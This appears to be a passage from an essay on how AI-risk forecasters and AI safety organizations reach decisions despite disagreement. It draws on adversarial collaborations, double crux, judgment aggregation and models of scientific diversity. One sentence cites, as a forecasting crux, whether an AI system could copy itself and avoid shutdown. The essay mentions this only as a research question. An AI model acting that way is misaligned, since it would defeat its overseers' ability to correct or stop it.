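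Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned position left out that group's first argument, that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. The skeptics had made the mirror-image argument themselves, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Each group thus put the burden of proof on the other, with the concerned group treating extinction as the default and the skeptics treating survival as the default.

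Another commenter thought an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, especially when its believers would be some of the most important people in history if it were true. The worry about motivation is reasonable, but the superforecasters' records were mostly on political questions that resolved within two years, and the later scoring showed that they had been more wrong about AI than the experts were.

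### Looking for a question that would change both minds

The video calls used an idea close to double crux, a method taught at workshops by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in Berkeley. A crux is a claim that would change your mind about the main question if you changed your mind about it. Two people who disagree each list their cruxes and look for one they share. They then investigate that claim instead of arguing about the main question.

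Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that working with an AI company is a good idea, and Ben thinks there is an 80% chance. After discussing it, they find that both estimates depend largely on whether the company would let them publish an unfavorable report uncut.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the company would allow it | 20% | 80% |
| Cooperation is a good idea, if it would | 70% | 90% |
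| Cooperation is a good idea, if it wouldn't | 20% | 40% |
| Overall view now | 30% | 80% |

Whatever the answer is, the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 20. They can find the answer by asking the company to put it in the contract. The method can't remove the remaining 20 points, which come from something else.

Double crux works worst when there is no question whose answer would change both people's minds. Rosenberg and colleagues collected about 250 ideas for cruxes that would resolve by 2030 and had participants forecast the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their AI risk forecasts by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

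Some of this follows mathematically, because a person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A skeptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance therefore can't expect to end up above 1% more than a tenth of the time. But the two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were about whether researchers could make AI systems safe, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power, so answering one side's question would often not change the other's view.

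Better-informed participants had the same difficulty in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's conversations of late 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, debated with researchers including Richard Ngo, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano about how hard it would be to make AI safe and how fast AI was likely to progress, and the institute published the logs. All of them took AI risk seriously, but their main disagreements remained after long exchanges, and Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding any near-term event on which their theories gave different forecasts.

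The clearest testable disagreement Christiano and Yudkowsky found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. An observer who had thought the two equally likely to be right about the pace of progress should then have moved to about two to one in Yudkowsky's favor. That is a modest result for so much discussion, but people who never look for a testable difference don't get even that. It is only weak evidence on whether Yudkowsky is right that AI will probably kill everyone.

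Academics who work together to resolve a dispute have done somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried this, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. However, those scholars could usually run an experiment.

### Easy agreement and stubborn disagreement

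People who already share an outlook can converge quickly. In 2026, six forecasters at the AI Futures Project agreed on 2027 within three months, largely because of one report. By contrast, the skeptics and the concerned participants spent about a thousand combined hours on their disagreement and finished with almost the same views they started with.

The six people in the first group shared a model and sources, so their speed shows only that the evidence persuaded people like them, not that they reasoned better than the second group. Most staff at an AI safety organization would have belonged to the concerned group, so if they agree on 20% in a meeting, they have tested that number only against colleagues whose estimates were already near it.

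Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly go on disagreeing once each knows the other's estimate. So people who remain at 0.12% and 20% after eight weeks must be starting from different assumptions or making mistakes, and the discussion doesn't reveal who is making them. One finding suggests that loyalty to a camp plays a part. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants expect their peers to change their minds only for good reasons. But if everyone waits for people they trust to move first, a camp can keep its view long after the evidence has changed.

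Averaging the two sides doesn't settle the matter either, because the answer depends on the formula. The ordinary mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, gives about 1.7%. No outcome has ever shown which formula works for questions like this.

Opposed camps sometimes err in the same direction. The experts and the superforecasters disagreed sharply about AI in 2022, but both gave too low a probability to all four scored AI outcomes. No weighting of their forecasts would have given any of those outcomes even a 50% chance.

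In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions about AI roughly every month. The panel should show whose forecasts are tracking events much sooner than the 2022 tournament did. Most of the questions from the 2023 project will resolve by 2030. Even if one side turns out to have understood the AI of 2030 much better, people will still have to decide how much more to trust its forecast for 2100.

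## From separate judgments to one strategy

The skeptics and the worried researchers finished eight weeks of calls with forecasts of 0.12% and 20%. If they had been running an organization together, they would still have had to agree on a budget. An organization needs a single plan, but its members can choose one without agreeing on a forecast. Pressing them to agree on a forecast can discard information that would help them choose the plan.

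Suppose half of a twelve-person nonprofit gives a 70% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028, and the other half gives 10%. After a meeting, everyone says 40%. Before the meeting, the first six could have named something they expected to see within six months, such as an AI system finishing week-long research projects without help, and the other six would have bet against it. The organization could have chosen a plan that made sense under either view for those six months, then checked which group was right, but it can't do this once everyone gives the same estimate.

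Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a similar loss using two old theories of burning. On the phlogiston theory, burning things release a substance and should get lighter, while on the oxygen theory they take up gas and can get heavier. The evidence first favored phlogiston, then oxygen. Simulated scientists who assigned a probability to each theory went through a period of doubt and then switched. Those who kept only one blended estimate adjusted it, with no sign that their explanation had changed.

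In another simulation, half the scientists observed only gas and the other half only weight. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group kept favoring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favored each theory, both groups came to favor oxygen. Colleagues at an AI safety organization could likewise report separately what they expect if AI progress is fast and how likely they think fast progress is.

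### Three directors and two questions

Even simple yes-or-no votes can leave a group with a contradiction. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe direct a nonprofit that lobbies for AI laws. They are considering whether to stop lobbying and instead help AI companies adopt voluntary safeguards. They agree that this makes sense only if AI will be transformative soon and regulation will come too late.

| | AI will be transformative soon | Regulation will come too late | Adopt the new strategy |
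|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for the strategy and rejects the strategy. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had found the same pattern in a court of three judges, who must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant breached it, and so whether the defendant is liable. With three premises, a group can even reject the conclusion unanimously while majorities accept every premise. In List and Pettit's example, three workers consider a pay cut to fund a safety device. A different majority accepts each premise, that the danger is serious, that the device is effective and that the cut is bearable, yet all three workers oppose the cut.

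Changing the voting rule won't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee consistent answers to every question if it counts all members equally and treats every question the same way.

If the directors vote on the premises and let the results determine the strategy, they adopt a plan that two of the three think is a mistake. Only Ana was in the majority on both premises, but the minutes won't show this. If they vote on the strategy directly, the minutes will record that it lost but not that its opponents had different reasons. If lawmakers then abandon a bill that Ben was counting on, his objection disappears and the strategy would win two to one, but nobody reading the minutes would know to hold another vote.

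The two procedures also lead to different mistakes. Suppose each director is right about each claim 70% of the time and all their errors are independent.

| What is true | Voting on premises gives the right decision | Voting on the strategy gives the right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 61% | 49% |
| Only one claim | 83% | 89% |
| Neither claim | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the strategy favors whatever the organization already does, because a director has to accept both claims before voting for change. This bias is reasonable if a wrong change would be hard to undo, but bad if the greater danger is failing to notice that the world has changed.

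An organization can also reach a contradiction without voting on all three questions together. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defense spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Similarly, a nonprofit that publishes a short AI timeline in one report and a pessimistic view of regulation in another may have publicly accepted the case for a strategy most of its staff oppose.

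*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that majority voting gives consistent results if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The three directors can't do this. Chloe alone rejects the first claim, Ben alone rejects the second, and Ana alone accepts the strategy, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Colleagues who differ mainly in how alarmed they are about AI will fit on a line and so will rarely meet the dilemma, but this doesn't make their shared premises any more likely to be true.

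The problem is smaller when the directors give probabilities. Suppose Ana gives each claim 80%, Ben gives them 90% and 30%, and Chloe gives them 30% and 90%. If the claims are independent, the directors' chances that both hold are 64%, 27% and 27%, which average 39%. Averaging each claim first and then multiplying gives 44%. At 44%, the new strategy is worth adopting if its benefit when both claims hold is at least 1.25 times the loss when they don't. At 39%, the benefit must be at least about 1.5 times the loss. The order of the steps changes the decision only when the ratio falls between those two values, so the directors would do better to discuss benefits and losses than procedure.

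### Dividing researchers between ideas

A research organization's strategy can include several bets. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked what happens when every scientist sensibly works on the most promising idea. His example is a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. X-ray images are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with models, so every chemist uses X-rays. If X-rays can't reveal the structure, all the chemists fail.

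Kitcher separates believing a theory from pursuing it. Everyone can agree that one theory is better while some of them work on another. In the 1920s and 1930s, physicists seemed to have shown that continents could not move, but a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thought this was better for geology than everyone giving up.

In his first model, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

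p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly effort pays off. Suppose a safety organization has twelve researchers and two approaches, A with p = 0.6 and B with p = 0.3, of which at most one can work. With k = 0.3, each extra researcher closes about a quarter of the remaining gap to p.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that one approach succeeds |
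|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 58% |
| 10 | 2 | 71% |
| 9 | 3 | 74% |
| 7 | 5 | 76% |

Even if everyone thinks A is twice as promising as B, the best division can still be seven researchers on A and five on B. Starting with all twelve on A, moving two to B provides most of the gain. But if k is 0.05, so that each researcher closes only about 5% of the gap, all twelve should work on A.

Ambition can produce a similar division. If everyone wanted only the credit, and those who chose the winning approach shared it equally, nine of the twelve would settle on A and three on B, because a larger group on A would leave each member too small a share. This works less well when an approach needs a critical mass, since one person who moves to B alone achieves nothing there. Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory director to move a whole group at once. In AI safety, funders have that power. If they reward only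 the direction they already favor, they remove the advantage of choosing a neglected one.

Kitcher assumes that everyone will recognize a correct answer when somebody finds it. In much of AI safety, people may not recognize it, and then the two groups could each keep believing in their own approach.

### When researchers share too quickly

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows how quickly a community can stop trying different options. Four medical researchers give a new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better than the old one, so only the last two test it. The new treatment is better, but each of them gets an unlucky result that would be 1.5 times as likely if it were worse. After all four share their results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody tests the treatment again, so nobody finds the mistake. If the most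 optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, they would have been at about 56% and kept testing.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. In the standard version, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher treats 1,000 patients per round. Ten researchers who all see one another's results settle on the better treatment in about 89% of simulations. When the ten are arranged in a ring and see only their two neighbors' results, they settle on it in about 97%, but take much longer.

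The ring's advantage depends on how hard the question is. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that it fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank as samples or communities grew. With 100 researchers and the original success rate of 50.1%, full sharing led to the right answer 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring led to the right answer every time but took 1,977 rounds.

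AI safety research has few people, little data and options that are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues found an effect under these conditions, but they doubt that anyone knows which real communities resemble which model. The models also give conflicting results. *Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2025) reports that simulated groups agreed on the truth most often with a moderate number of connections and weak clustering, meaning that a person's contacts mostly don't know each other. AI safety probably has strong clustering, because much of its staff works in a handful of buildings.

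The loss in Zollman's model happens because researchers learn about a treatment only by using it. The same applies to research directions, since an approach that everyone has dropped produces no new results. But evidence about AI progress arrives whatever a forecaster believes, so the model doesn't fit AI timelines. Hallgren's simulated scientists also kept receiving measurements whichever theory they favored, which explains why more sharing helped them.

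Even for research directions, hiding results is a poor remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer that researchers keep testing both options, or follow a rule about how much data they need before dropping one. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five ways to prevent a community from settling too early and found that greater accuracy often required many more resources. Zollman's later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), adds that some ways of keeping variety can split a community into hostile camps. A safety organization could instead share all its data and guarantee a team working on an unpopular approach eighteen months of funding.

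### Acting without agreement

The simplest way for a funder to act on several views is to split its money among them. In a 2016 essay, Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argued for putting significant resources behind each worldview the funder found highly plausible, partly because of diminishing returns. If every doubling of the money spent on an approach adds the same benefit, a funder with $10 million who assigns 60% probability to one worldview and 40% to another should spend $6 million on the first and $4 million on the second.

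The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from donors including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its advisers don't have to agree on how to divide the money. Each adviser separately rates how valuable it would be to give each applicant more, and the fund's software turns the ratings into a proposed division. The fund designed this process to favor projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that all the advisers moderately like.

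Letting any one adviser approve a project is dangerous when the project could do harm, such as publishing a method that attackers could use. If each of six advisers has a 10% chance of wrongly favoring a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 47%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A funder can let one enthusiast approve projects that would at worst waste money, and require a majority for projects that could hurt other people.

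Forecasters can publish their numbers side by side. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project gave separate median dates for the automation of coding, mid 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid 2030 for Eli Lifland. A funder considering a three-year program starting that month needed to know that one forecaster expected this before the program ended and the other after, which the average, mid 2029, would have hidden. Readers could also see some of the inputs, including that Kokotajlo thought the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 months and Lifland thought every 4.5. Meanwhile, the two continued working on a joint scenario.

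Written dissents do the same for decisions. When Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $3.75 million in 2017, it disclosed that its technical advisers were, on balance, still skeptical of the institute's research. One outside reviewer had been very impressed, and Open Philanthropy thought the work had some chance of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from other safety research. METR likewise noted in its November report that some of its team did not share the main estimate. A dissent is most useful if it includes a prediction and a date for rereading it, because otherwise the organization will probably remember it only if the dissenter was right.

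People who have recorded their dissent can still help carry out the plan. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, popularized the phrase "disagree and commit" in a 2017 letter to shareholders, where he described approving a television show he had doubts about because his team believed in it. Bezos was deferring to his staff. When staff are expected to defer to the boss, as they are at most organizations, the phrase can become a polite way to end an argument. To prevent this, the director should say when the question will reopen. An employee who thinks the plan could contribute to a catastrophe may still reasonably refuse to commit, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic.

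A group can also agree in advance on what would make it reverse its decision, even if its members disagree about whether that will happen. Suppose Ben and Chloe want to work with an AI company and Ana doesn't. They could agree to end the arrangement if the company gives them fewer than five days with its next model or asks them to cut a finding. Ana thinks the company will probably do one of these things and the others think it won't, so both sides can accept the condition.

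Somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter named nobody outside the company to decide whether a rival qualified. Anthropic also sets its thresholds in advance, but it applies them itself, and by August 2026 it had rewritten the one it used in February. An organization can make its conditions harder to evade by asking an outsider to judge whether they have been met and announcing any change before the event they cover.

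### The price of variety, and of haste

All of this takes time. A twelve-person organization that splits into three teams of four may also find each team too small to finish anything. Outsiders may hear mixed messages, and a lawmaker who sees two forecast dates can quote whichever is more convenient. A single message can also mislead. Many readers took the year in the title of *AI 2027* to be its authors' shared forecast, although some of the authors expected events to take longer. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that methods for keeping variety can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

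People who expect dangerous AI within two years have a stronger objection, which is that there is no time to let a second approach mature. Kitcher has a formula for this. Suppose two plans have chances q₁ and q₂ of being right, adding up to 1, and the first is more likely. If everyone works on the right plan, the group gains u₁, and if everyone works on the wrong one, it loses u₁. If the group divides, it has a chance p of finding out which plan is right and gaining a smaller amount, u₂, and otherwise it gains nothing. Dividing is better when

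p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Urgency favors concentration because an early success is worth more than a late one, which raises u₁ relative to u₂. But Kitcher's formula also includes the loss when everyone is wrong. For example, one plan could have a 60% chance and the other a 40% chance, with p = 0.8, u₂ = 60, and a gain and a loss that differ.

| Gain if everyone backs the right plan | Loss if everyone backs the wrong plan | Expected value, everyone on the likelier plan | Expected value, divided |
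|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 48 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 48 |
| 300 | 300 | 60 | 48 |
| 300 | 500 | −20 | 48 |

In the first row a mistake causes no loss, so the group should concentrate. In the third, urgency has tripled both the gain and the loss, and concentrating is still better. In the last, the loss has grown more than the gain, and dividing is better. Short AI timelines could produce either of the last two rows. A group in a hurry gains more from being right early, but it has less time to find and correct a mistake that everyone shares. People who say there is no time for variety are usually thinking about the gain, and they need to estimate the loss as well.

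People who all favor one plan are likely to overestimate its chance of success. If the 60% in the table should be 50%, the third row's expected value for concentrating falls from 60 to zero.

An organization can also maintain variety with only a few people. In the example with twelve researchers, moving two produced most of the gain. An organization that expects transformative AI in 2028 can start on its main plan this week, leave two people on the alternative, and have them report in March instead of after eighteen months.
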